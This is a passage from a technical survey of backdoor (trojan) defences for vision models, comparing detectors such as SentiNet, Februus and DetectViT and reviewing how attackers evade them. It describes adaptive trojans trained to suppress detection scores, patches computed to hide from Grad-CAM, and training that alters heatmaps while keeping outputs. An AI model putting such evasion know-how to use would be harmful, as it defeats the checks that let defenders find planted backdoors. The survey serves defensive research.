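DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a set of clean images. The defender needs only 64 to 128 clean images, which can be unlabelled and come from a different dataset. In the main tests, Huang and colleagues used 128 photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

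| Attack | Model | Trigger | Detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T classifier | One patch | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S classifier | Several patches | 90.80% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | One patch | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, which writes captions | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.00% | 3.00% |

Both scores are necessary, because the consistency score alone caught none of the BadVision images and the entropy score alone caught only 44.2% of the TrojViT ones. On five further attacks, including one with a low-frequency pattern, DetectViT detected 93.4% to 99.4% of triggered images and flagged 0.6% to 7.1% of clean ones. It also works on captioning models, which produce no class labels for SentiNet's test to count.

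The false alarm rate depends heavily on the calibration images. For BadCLIP, the 0.17% rate applies only to calibration on iNaturalist. With 128 images from any of the six other datasets that Huang and colleagues tried, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%. A defender who has clean images from the system's own camera can reduce this uncertainty by calibrating on them.

DetectViT takes 12 to 23 milliseconds per image. Most of that time is spent running the network as usual, which computes the attention weights anyway. Comparing the heads adds negligible time.

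Huang and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who trains the trojan to keep the scores low. Penalising only the consistency score did not help against BadViT or BadCLIP detection, because the entropy score rose instead. Penalising both had mixed results:

| Attack | Scores penalised | Detected | Attack success rate | Performance on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.0% |
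| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4% |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | 85.4 |
| BadVision | Entropy only | 0% | 35% | 85.2 |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 83.0 |

The last column gives accuracy, or a caption-quality score for BadVision. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signals without destroying the attack, but the BadVision result does not support so strong a claim. When only the entropy score was penalised, the attack still worked on 35% of triggered images, DetectViT flagged none of them, and the captions of clean images were almost as good as before. An attacker who can try several times might accept that success rate. The TrojViT test was uninformative because that attack changes only the classification head, so the penalty had nothing to act on.

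DetectViT also depends on a CLS token, which some transformers lack, and it can't detect attacks that use naturally unusual images as triggers.

### How the defences compare

The times below come from different hardware, networks and image sizes, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last column describes published tests.

| Defence | Signal | Data needed | Cost | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
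| SentiNet | Effect of the highlighted region on other images | Clean images | About 2.5 s per image (estimate) | Patches; misses most blended or warped triggers |
| Februus | Peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap | Clean images, some with labels | 6–30 ms per image | Patches; weak when pattern and position vary |
| MISA | Abnormal attribution map, then effect of its strongest features on other images | Clean images | 93–290 ms per image | Patches, scattered pixels, filters and smooth patterns |
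| AntidoteRT | Neuron values; Grad-CAM++ for repair only | Labelled clean and triggered images | Up to 23 min once, then 70 ms per image | Fixed patches; detects a style change but rarely repairs it |
| NeuronInspect (offline) | Compact, smooth and persistent input-gradient heatmaps | Clean images | 4–54 s per model | Patches; one translucent trigger |
| Blocking, by Subramanya and colleagues | Peak of the GradRollout heatmap | Rough size of the trigger | One extra run of the network | Small patches, on transformers |
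| DetectViT | Agreement and spread of attention heads | 64–128 clean images from any source | Almost none beyond the normal run | Patches and whole-image patterns, on transformers with a CLS token |

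## When a heatmap finds the trigger and when it does not

SentiNet, Februus and the blocking defence of Subramanya and colleagues all assume that the heatmap of a triggered image will point to the trigger. That premise combines four claims:

- The trigger fills a compact region of the image.
- The trigger dominates the score of the target class.
- The heatmap shows what dominates the score.
- The attacker cannot break the link between the heatmap and what dominates the score.

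The last claim concerns attackers who deliberately manipulate the heatmap. Each of the others can fail independently, even without such an attack.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted three types of trojan in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first type used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which were compact, dominated the score and worked on 92% to 98% of images. The second redrew the whole picture in a certain style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and worked on 82% to 100%, so a trigger can dominate the score without being confined to one region. The third used everyday objects such as forks and doughnuts, which were confined to one region but worked on only 31% to 43% of images.

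A heatmap can miss even a compact and dominant trigger. Grad-CAM relies on gradients, which measure the effect of slight changes, but a defence needs to measure the effect of removing the trigger. Suppose a feature map has the value *v* on a sticker, and the later layers add 5*v* to the class score, up to a limit of 10. If *v* is 4, the sticker adds the full 10. Removing it would lower the score by that amount, but changing *v* slightly would have no effect, so the gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM gives the sticker no weight. Researchers call this problem gradient saturation.

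### Using trojans to score heatmaps

Testers usually can't judge whether a heatmap is correct, because they don't know what determined the network's prediction. When they plant a trojan trigger themselves, they know what the heatmap should highlight. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used such triggers to compare seven heatmap methods.

One study used 36 trojaned ImageNet networks, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had a single target class and a grey square as the trigger, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger that differed from the others in texture, colour or shape. The trigger was either in the lower right corner or at a random position.

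Lin and colleagues drew 100 test images and computed heatmaps for the triggered versions that fooled each network. They drew a box around the most prominent part of each heatmap and measured four things:

- **Overlap** is the score Subramanya and colleagues used, the shared area of box and trigger divided by their total area.
- **Recovering rate** is the share of images that the network labels correctly after the pixels inside the box revert to those of the original image.
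- **Recovering difference** is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair.
- **Computation cost** is the time each heatmap takes.

The recovering rate is the closest to what Februus does, but it is more generous, because Februus has to guess the original pixels. Averaging the published scores over the networks gives:

| Method | Overlap | Recovered, ResNet-50 | Recovered, VGG-16 | Recovered, AlexNet |
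|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| Input gradients | 0.44 | 73% | 74% | 81% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 82% | 72% | 76% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 89% | 56% | 46% |

Guided backpropagation computes input gradients but discards negative signals during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME alter parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. All three must run the network many times, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

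Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap of the seven methods and the lowest recovering rate on two of the three networks. On ResNet-50, however, it recovered almost as many images as LIME. Lin and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM's box covered the entire trigger on ResNet-50, but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16 and AlexNet.

Overlap does not distinguish between these cases. Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.17 for both a randomly placed 20-pixel trigger on ResNet-50 and a 40-pixel corner trigger on VGG-16, but the recovering rates were 97% and 13%, respectively. A box that contains the whole 20-pixel trigger and has an overlap of 0.17 is about six times the trigger's size, but still covers less than 5% of a standard 224-pixel image. A defence that removes the trigger can therefore still work if the box is too large, but not if it is too small.

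ResNet-50's coarse 7-by-7 grid may have helped Grad-CAM locate small triggers. A 20-pixel trigger fills only 0.4 of a cell, but the large cells produce a box wide enough to contain it. Large triggers were harder to locate, and Grad-CAM's recovering rate on ResNet-50 fell to 47% when the trigger was a 60-pixel square at a random position.

These results raise concerns about SentiNet and Februus but do not test either defence. Lin and colleagues drew the boxes with an edge-detection algorithm, whereas Doan and colleagues tuned Februus's threshold for each task and stopped nearly every attack on a VGG-16 face network. Some of the recovering rates also seem to come from very few images. In one VGG-16 setting, all seven rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that only about four images counted towards them.

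A mask can fail even when it covers almost the whole trigger. In one AlexNet experiment, the pixels left uncovered still caused a misclassification. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also object that the trigger may not be the only reason the prediction changed in these tests. For example, a large square might hide part of the object, making the correct class less likely even without a trojan.

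### Edges and sanity checks

Casper and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM itself, on a trojaned ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They measured how well each method's heatmaps correlated with the trigger's true location in 100 images. They also tested an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector.

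Guided Grad-CAM had the highest overlap in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but here it was not among the methods that beat the edge detector on average. Differences in measurement may explain part of this. A heatmap that traces only the outline of a trigger correlates poorly with a filled square, but a box drawn around the outline fits the trigger well.

A patch usually has sharp edges, so a heatmap method could highlight it without revealing anything about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests that expose such methods. One test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Both should produce heatmaps that differ clearly from those of the properly trained network.

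When the network's weights were randomised, the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and input gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided Grad-CAM's high overlap with triggers is therefore poor evidence that its heatmaps show what the network relied on.

Grad-CAM's result was less clear-cut on one measure, structural similarity (SSIM). When Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from before and after randomizing the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

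Passing both tests shows that a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, but not that it highlights the right place. A faithful heatmap flipped from left to right would still change whenever the weights or labels changed, so it would pass, but it would show a trigger from the lower left corner in the lower right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

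### Cues that nobody knows to look for

Networks can also learn to rely on spurious cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that accompany a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. These cues work much like triggers that nobody planted. People often inspect heatmaps for them, but *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that this assumes the method doesn't miss anything influential.

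Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by comparing normal networks with networks that relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The experiments used input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so they are only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

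If a network relied on the tag, its heatmaps highlighted the tag in images that contained it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the tag or stripes, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network.

Heatmaps of normal networks often highlighted the tag too. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. On photographs of dogs, input gradients scored 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. A conspicuous patch can therefore stand out in a heatmap even if the network has no trojan. SentiNet can tolerate this because it then tests whether the region has the same effect on other images, a check that a person judging the heatmap by eye lacks.

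The same study asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network for use. For networks that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 from people who saw only the predictions and 3 from people who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The SmoothGrad group's median was still 3 when the researchers told them about possible cues. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the heatmaps highlighted the background that a faulty network relied on, but participants were unsure about the network and did not reject it.

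Run-time defences have an advantage over these participants. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for the class associated with the suspected cue, on an image that contains that cue. A run-time defence does this during a successful attack without knowing the trigger, because the input image contains the trigger and the predicted class is the attacker's target.

Software may also find information in heatmaps that people miss. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether a network relied on a spurious cue. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. But the training used 70 networks with each cue and 70 without it, which a defender facing an unknown trojan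 would not have.

### Triggers that leave no region to cut out

Some triggers would defeat a cut-out defence even if the heatmap were perfectly faithful.

A blended trigger is a faint picture mixed into the entire image. If the mix is 10% trigger, an image pixel of value 200 mixed with a trigger pixel of value 100 becomes 190. Every pixel contains a little of the trigger, so cutting out a tenth of the image leaves nine tenths of the trigger. Removing enough to stop the attack could remove most of the image.

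Some attacks, such as WaNet, use a slight warp of the image as the trigger. The warp only shifts the image's own details, so there is no added pattern to remove.

An input-specific trigger is different for every image. In the ISSBA attack, it is also nearly invisible and spreads across the picture. SentiNet could miss such a trigger even with an accurate heatmap, because its pasting test only catches patterns that work on many images.

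A spatial-relation trigger is a particular arrangement of ordinary objects, none of which activates the trojan by itself.

When a trigger fills the whole image, Grad-CAM's rescaled heatmap will usually still have a hot spot, so the defence will cut out something, probably part of a real object. This fits SentiNet's very low detection rates for blended and warped triggers on CIFAR10. But these triggers can still leave traces in the network's inner layers, where MISA detected most of the triggers.

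### Recent attacks and the evidence from pictures

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) built a trojan for object detectors that is triggered by the spatial relation between objects. The trigger was a person under an umbrella, and in one version of the attack the detector labelled that person as a stop sign. The attacker changed only labels, in 1,779 of 118,287 training images. In six videos with varied lighting, distance and viewing angle, the attack succeeded in 99.67% of frames on the detector YOLOv3 and 99.18% on the newer YOLOv8. When the umbrella was not in the right position, the trojan activated in 1.13% of frames on YOLOv3 and 3.92% on YOLOv8.

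Another version made the detector miss the person. This is difficult for any defence that computes a heatmap for the predicted class, because the detector makes no prediction for that person.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from one figure of example heatmaps that Grad-CAM fails to reveal the trigger. In the stop-sign example, the highlighted areas spread naturally over the person and the umbrella, and in the disappearance example, nothing relevant stands out.

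*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attacks image encoders, which learn to describe images without labels and are then used by other people to build classifiers. The attack generates a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each image. It succeeded between 93.14% and 99.67% of the time on nine combinations of datasets. Here too, the claim that the attack evades Grad-CAM is based on a single figure, in which the heatmaps of a clean and a trojaned model look much alike.

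Both papers give measurements for other defences. Zhao and colleagues report that Detector Cleanse, a run-time detector, caught 16.7% of the misclassification attacks and 3.3% of the disappearance attacks, which correspond to five and one out of 30 triggered samples. The samples are small, but the test has a decision rule and a result. In the DSBA experiments, a detector called Beatrix was right less than half the time, compared with more than 96.9% of the time against an older attack.

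Grad-CAM alone is not a defence, because it has no rule for rejecting or repairing an image. Attack papers often present a few unremarkable heatmaps as evidence of resistance to Grad-CAM, but SentiNet and Februus would test or remove the highlighted region whether or not it looked suspicious. A few examples also can't show how often a method fails, and the sanity checks give good reason to distrust judging heatmaps by eye.

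The conclusion may still be right for DSBA. Its triggers are faint and differ between images, so SentiNet's pasting test would probably fail. The conclusion is less certain for CIS-BA. If Februus removed the umbrella and painted in the background, it would also remove the arrangement that activates the trojan. Zhao and colleagues attribute Detector Cleanse's poor result to the way it adds features to the image, which breaks the trigger. If so, a repair that happened to break the trigger might work. If Februus removed the person instead, the false stop sign would disappear, but the car or camera would not detect the person. Only a test of the full defence could show which happens more often.

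### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would run the complete defence, including the mask and the final decision. The testers would choose its settings using only clean images, as a real defender must. For a detector such as SentiNet, they would report the share of successful attacks it catches and the share of clean images it flags. For Februus, they would report how many attacks still succeed and the network's accuracy on triggered and clean images.

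Testing the heatmap separately would help show why a defence failed. Yang and colleagues use trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that fall inside the mask. Reports of recall need to include the mask's size, because a mask over the whole image always has a recall of 100%.

For triggers that fill the image, it is more informative to restore the highlighted pixels and see how much of the trojan's effect remains. Let *x* be the clean image, *A*(*x*) the triggered one and *M* the mask, with 1 in the highlighted region. The restored image is

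*x̂* = *M* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *A*(*x*)

If *s* is the score of the target class, the share of the trigger's effect that remains is

(*s*(*x̂*) − *s*(*x*)) / (*s*(*A*(*x*)) − *s*(*x*))

If a stop sign's "speed limit" score is 2 without the trigger, 12 with it and 4 after restoration, the remaining share of the trigger's effect is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2, so the highlighted region accounted for the other 80%. Yang and colleagues also measure how much the correct class's score recovers, because a method could lower the target class's score without restoring the right answer.

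Testers should compare these results with several baselines. Restoring a random region of the same size would show how much it matters that the heatmap selects the region, and using an edge detector instead would show whether the heatmap does better than a method that only marks conspicuous objects. Testers should also compute the heatmap of the same triggered image on a network without a trojan, since a bright patch may stand out there too. They should also run the defence against an ordinary patch trojan. If it misses that as well, the problem may be a badly configured defence rather than a stealthy attack.

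## Changing the heatmap by changing the image

An attacker who cannot alter the network can still try to change the image so that the heatmap moves but the predicted label stays the same. Researchers have known since 2017 that such changes exist for several kinds of heatmap. Most of the known attacks alter pixels all over the image, so it is less clear whether they would help an attacker who can only add a sticker.

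### Why a tiny change can move a heatmap

A function with two inputs shows how a label and its explanation can come apart:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *e* sin(*x*₂/*e*²), with *e* = 0.01

A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so the second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. For practical purposes the output is just *x*₁. The gradients give a different impression:

∂*f*/∂*x*₁ = 1 and ∂*f*/∂*x*₂ = cos(*x*₂/*e*²)/*e*

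The gradient for *x*₂ swings between −100 and 100. The wave is very low but also very short, repeating every 0.0006 or so, which makes its sides steep. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two pixels, and a network answers "stop" whenever *f* is above 0.5. With *x*₁ fixed at 1, three almost identical images give these results:

| *x*₂ | Output | Label | Gradient for *x*₁ | Gradient for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
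| 0 | 1.00 | stop | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000157 | 1.01 | stop | 1 | 0 |
| 0.000314 | 1.00 | stop | 1 | −100 |

A heatmap of gradient sizes would rate *x*₂ a hundred times as important as *x*₁ in the first image and irrelevant in the second, even though the label stays the same and removing *x*₂ would barely affect the output. The large gradient exaggerates a tiny effect, which is the reverse of gradient saturation, where a gradient of zero hides a large effect.

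Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first showed on real networks that faint changes to an image can drastically change its heatmap without changing its label. They altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had labelled correctly. The attack could also draw a heatmap towards a region chosen in advance. They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image. They did not test Grad-CAM. They attribute the effect to the way a deep network divides the space of possible images into many nearly flat pieces with abrupt joins between them. A small step across a join hardly affects the score but can change the gradient's direction.

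Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the whole heatmap. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat photograph, and another image so that its heatmap spelled out a message. Their attacks used the network's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the network. They tested 100 images on each of six heatmap methods, again not including Grad-CAM. The network, VGG-16, gave every altered image its original label, and its outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

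### The curvature argument

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. The images that give a class the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Neighbouring images have nearly the same gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but where it curves strongly, the gradient can change direction sharply over a short distance while the score stays constant.

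Let *p* and *q* be two nearby images on the surface, and *n* the gradient scaled to length 1. The central result limits how much the scaled gradient can change:

‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ |λ| *d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ β*K* *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here λ is the strongest curvature near the two images, and *d* is the distance between them along the surface. *K* depends on the network's weights. The proof replaces the network's ReLU activation function, which has a corner at zero, with a rounded version, and β describes how sharply that version bends.

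Both factors on the right can be large even when two images look the same. In the two-pixel example, the surface is the wavy line where *f* equals 1, and its curvature reaches 1/*e*³, or one million. The first and third images in the table are 0.000314 apart in a straight line but about 0.02 apart along the wave, which is about 64 times as far.

The bound limits how much a heatmap can change, but it does not prove that a small change to any particular image would change its heatmap greatly. It also covers only the gradient method. As β grows, the rounded function approaches a true ReLU and the bound rises towards infinity, so the theorem gives no finite bound for an ordinary ReLU network. A smaller β tightens the bound, which is the idea behind smoothing as a remedy.

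Steep gradients cannot be the whole explanation either. Integrated gradients would handle the two-pixel function well, never giving *x*₂ a score larger than 0.01 when measured from a black image. Yet Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated integrated gradients on VGG-16 as successfully as the other methods.

This effect applies differently to Grad-CAM, because its gradients go back only to the last feature maps. In VGG-16, several layers follow those feature maps, so changing the image can change the weights that Grad-CAM gives them. A ResNet only averages each feature map and combines the averages in fixed proportions, so its Grad-CAM weights are the same for every image. An attacker can then move the heatmap only by changing what the feature maps detect or where they detect it.

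### Attacks that use the whole image

The experiments above provide little evidence about an attacker with a sticker, and they are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they appear. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) point out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that changing the whole image may create stronger evidence for the same class somewhere else. If faint noise makes the network detect a dog in a patch of grass, a heatmap that moves to the grass correctly describes the network's strange behaviour.

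Much of the evidence on how whole-image changes affect Grad-CAM itself consists of examples. Chou and colleagues added noise to an entire picture until VGG-16's heatmap for "toaster" looked the same as the one produced by a real adversarial patch. This shows that an attacker who controls every pixel can set a Grad-CAM heatmap quite precisely. The researchers excluded such an attacker from SentiNet's scope.

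Subramanya and colleagues tested a whole-image attack on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack changed the label and was also designed to spoil the heatmap of the original class. Boxes drawn from that heatmap missed the object in 76.0% of images, a modest increase from 66.7% before the attack and 67.7% after an attack on the label alone. A trojan defence would also use the heatmap for the new label, which this test did not measure.

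### Noise on top of a trojan trigger

Doan and colleagues ran the whole-image test closest to a trojan attack. They computed noise that drew Grad-CAM to a region of their choice, then added it at different strengths to pictures that carried a trigger. Strong noise misled Grad-CAM, but it also stopped the trojaned network from responding to the trigger.

This result is encouraging for Februus, but it rests on example pictures rather than a success rate. The noise was also designed only to move the heatmap, not to preserve the trigger's effect. Dombrowski and colleagues changed other kinds of heatmap while keeping the network's output almost constant, so noise designed to move the heatmap and preserve the trigger's effect might have worked better against the defence.

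An attacker who can alter every pixel and has a copy of the network may not need a trojan, because they can usually force a wrong label on an ordinary network. The trojan's advantage is that one fixed object works on many images with no further computation. An attacker who has to tailor noise to each image loses that advantage.

### Newer attacks need less access, or reach newer models

Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction. Two recent papers extend this work, though neither attacks Grad-CAM.

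Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the need for a copy of the network. Their attacker sees only the predictions and heatmaps that a system returns, and alters the image in a single step. The goal is to change the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the label and the picture's appearance. They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on ImageNet photographs, and compared the attack with plain random noise. These are the DeepLIFT SHAP results at one medium strength:

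| Network | Heatmap change, attack | Heatmap change, plain noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, plain noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The heatmap change is the sum of the absolute differences at every pixel, divided by the total of the original heatmap. A 100% change is smaller than it sounds, because two non-negative maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

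The attack worked much better than noise on the transformer but only slightly better on the ResNet. At the lowest strength, noise changed the ResNet's DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did (15.1% against 11.5%). Much of the ResNet result therefore reflects heatmaps that are unstable even without an attacker. The measure also ignores where the heatmap moves, so a map could change all over the image and score highly while still peaking on a trigger.

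The reduced access matters most for services that show users an explanation with each answer. SentiNet and Februus can work without showing their heatmaps to anyone, so an attacker would have to obtain them another way.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, the image-and-text model. Their heatmaps compare CLIP's internal description of each image patch with its description of a word such as "bench", and highlight the patches that match best. Their attack, X-Shift, is designed to move the highlights to something irrelevant, such as the ground, while CLIP still answers "bench". Babadi and Karimipour write that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters, but it uses gradients, so in practice an attacker needs a copy of the model. A copy of CLIP is easy to get because the model is public.

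The attack changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.004. To measure its effect on the heatmaps, Babadi and Karimipour took the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. A score of 1 means that the top patches stayed the same.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
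| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Even the lowest score, 0.45, means that about 62% of the top patches stayed top patches after the attack. At 0.87, about 93% did. On average, then, the attack shifts part of the highlighted area, and on some datasets only a small part. This is weaker than Babadi and Karimipour's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily.

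A further experiment raises doubts about what causes the shift. It compared the full attack with a version without the component for moving the explanation. In the published table, the reduced version disturbed the top patches more, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack, yet the text describes the reduced version's effect as minimal.

Changes computed for one CLIP model also had some effect on others, with overlaps between 0.59 and 0.86. An attacker without access to the exact model could therefore disturb its heatmaps, though less reliably.

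### Patches that have to hide themselves

An attacker who can change only a small patch of the image, such as by adding a sticker, has a harder task. The patch must cause the wrong label without showing up in the heatmap for that label. Patches are also a cleaner test of Grad-CAM. Since only the patch has changed, it must be the cause of the new label, so a heatmap that doesn't highlight it is misleading.

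Chou and colleagues tried two ways to defeat SentiNet's heatmap with a patch. They first tried to misdirect it by placing noise in the top left of a picture to create a hot spot in the bottom right, but the hot spot stayed near the noise. They concluded that misdirection seems infeasible, although they show only one example.

Next they tried to shrink the heatmap. This worked, but the patch lost its ability to control the label as the heatmap faded. They then computed patches to control the label and shrink the heatmap at once. They tried different balances between the two goals, testing 40 patches on 100 images each for every balance. At the best balance, about 10% of attempts both fooled the network and kept the patch hidden, meaning its overlap with the Grad-CAM region was below one half.

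They also considered patches that would interfere with SentiNet's search for other classes, causing it to trim its mask badly. They judged this very difficult based on reasoning about the algorithm, but did not test it experimentally.

Subramanya and colleagues pursued the same two goals with far more success. Their patches covered 8.2% of the image and sat in a top corner, usually away from the main object. For each patch, they measured the share of the heatmap's total that fell inside it, which would be 8.2% if the heatmap were even.

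| Network | Heatmap in an ordinary patch | Heatmap in a hidden patch | Target label reached, ordinary | Target label reached, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% |

The VGG-19 row covers 50,000 images. The GAIN network was trained partly on object outlines to improve its heatmaps, but this did not protect it.

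Hiding the patch from the heatmap lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG-19 but did not lower it on GAIN. Chou and colleagues had inferred that Grad-CAM captures something inherent in a patch, which an attacker cannot suppress without weakening the attack. These results show that the drop in success varies widely between settings and can be small.

### Why the two sets of results differ

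Subramanya and colleagues computed most of their patches for a single photograph and a fixed position, so each of those patches had to work only in that spot in that photograph. Chou and colleagues tried each of theirs on 100 photographs. A sticker on a real sign is closer to the second case, because the camera's view changes with distance, angle and light.

The definitions of success also differ. The 10% figure counts attempts that met both goals. The table above gives two separate averages, so it does not show how many images met both.

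A patch with a low share of the heatmap may still fall inside a defence's mask. If a patch covers 8.2% of the image and holds 6.8% of the heatmap, its average intensity is about 82% of that in the rest of the image. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the maximum, so if the heatmap is spread widely, the mask could include the patch along with much of the picture. Februus removes only what is above a threshold set at 50% to 80% of the maximum, so it would be more likely to leave the patch in place. Subramanya and colleagues did not run either defence.

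One of their experiments comes much closer to a sticker, because they computed a single patch for each of GAIN's 20 classes and tested it on photographs it had not been fitted to. Averaged over the classes, these hidden universal patches reached the target label 93.6% of the time, with 0.9% of the heatmap inside them. Ordinary universal patches reached it 98.8% of the time, with 69.6% inside. The hidden patches did worst for "cow", at 34.3%, but exceeded 90% for 17 of the 20 classes.

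The 10% that Chou and colleagues found is therefore not a general upper limit for universal patches. However, GAIN may be an easy target, because its heatmaps evidently miss some patches that weren't designed to evade them. The ordinary patch for "bus" received 0.0% of the heatmap, and the one for "plant" received 1.1%.

The two papers' results on moving the heatmap to a chosen place agree more than their conclusions suggest. Subramanya and colleagues worried that an unusually dark corner might give an attack away, so they made patches for the top left that were also designed to brighten the top right. The top right's share of the heatmap rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, roughly its share in an even heatmap, while the patch's own corner still held 15.0%. The patch could even out the heatmap, but it did not create a strong false peak in the top right. A defence can fail even without a false peak, because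 a mask that misses the patch is useless wherever it lands.

### How a patch can stay dark

Grad-CAM's formula helps to explain how a patch can control the label and receive so little of the heatmap. In a ResNet, the class score is a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Adding up the heatmap over all its cells, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ αₖᶜ *F*ₖ(*i*, *j*) = *y*ᶜ − *b*

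The total equals the class score, apart from the constant, so a patch that raises the target's score by 10 must add 10 to the total. This increase can appear in neighbouring cells that the patch doesn't cover, because each cell in the last layer responds to an area of the image much larger than the cell itself. If it does, the heatmap correctly shows where the evidence is in the last layer, but not which pixels produced it.

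Occlusion should be harder to fool this way, since covering the patch removes its influence wherever it appears. Subramanya and colleagues tested this on GAIN with patches designed only against Grad-CAM. Ordinary patches received 80.4% of the heatmap and hidden ones 31.6%, so the hidden patches were partly concealed here too. Their share of the heatmap was still almost four times their share of the image area.

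All of these patches attacked networks without a trojan. An attacker has less freedom to change a trojan trigger to hide it from Grad-CAM, because the trigger must keep the pattern the network learned during training. Doan and colleagues did not test changes confined to the trigger. They cite SentiNet's experiments as evidence that such changes cannot fool Grad-CAM, but elsewhere in the paper they call the question an open challenge. An attacker who controls training can avoid this constraint by choosing the trigger and the network's response to it together.

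## Changing the heatmap by changing the model

An attacker who controls training can shape a network's internal values as well as its outputs. Grad-CAM computes its heatmaps from those internal values, so two networks that give every image the same scores can still produce different heatmaps. An attacker can use this to hide a trigger from the heatmap.

### The same scores with a different heatmap

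The worked example for Grad-CAM had two feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 0.5 and −1. Suppose the class score is the sum of all the weighted values plus a constant, called the bias, as in a ResNet. If the bias is 0, the score is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0, and the heatmap is [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

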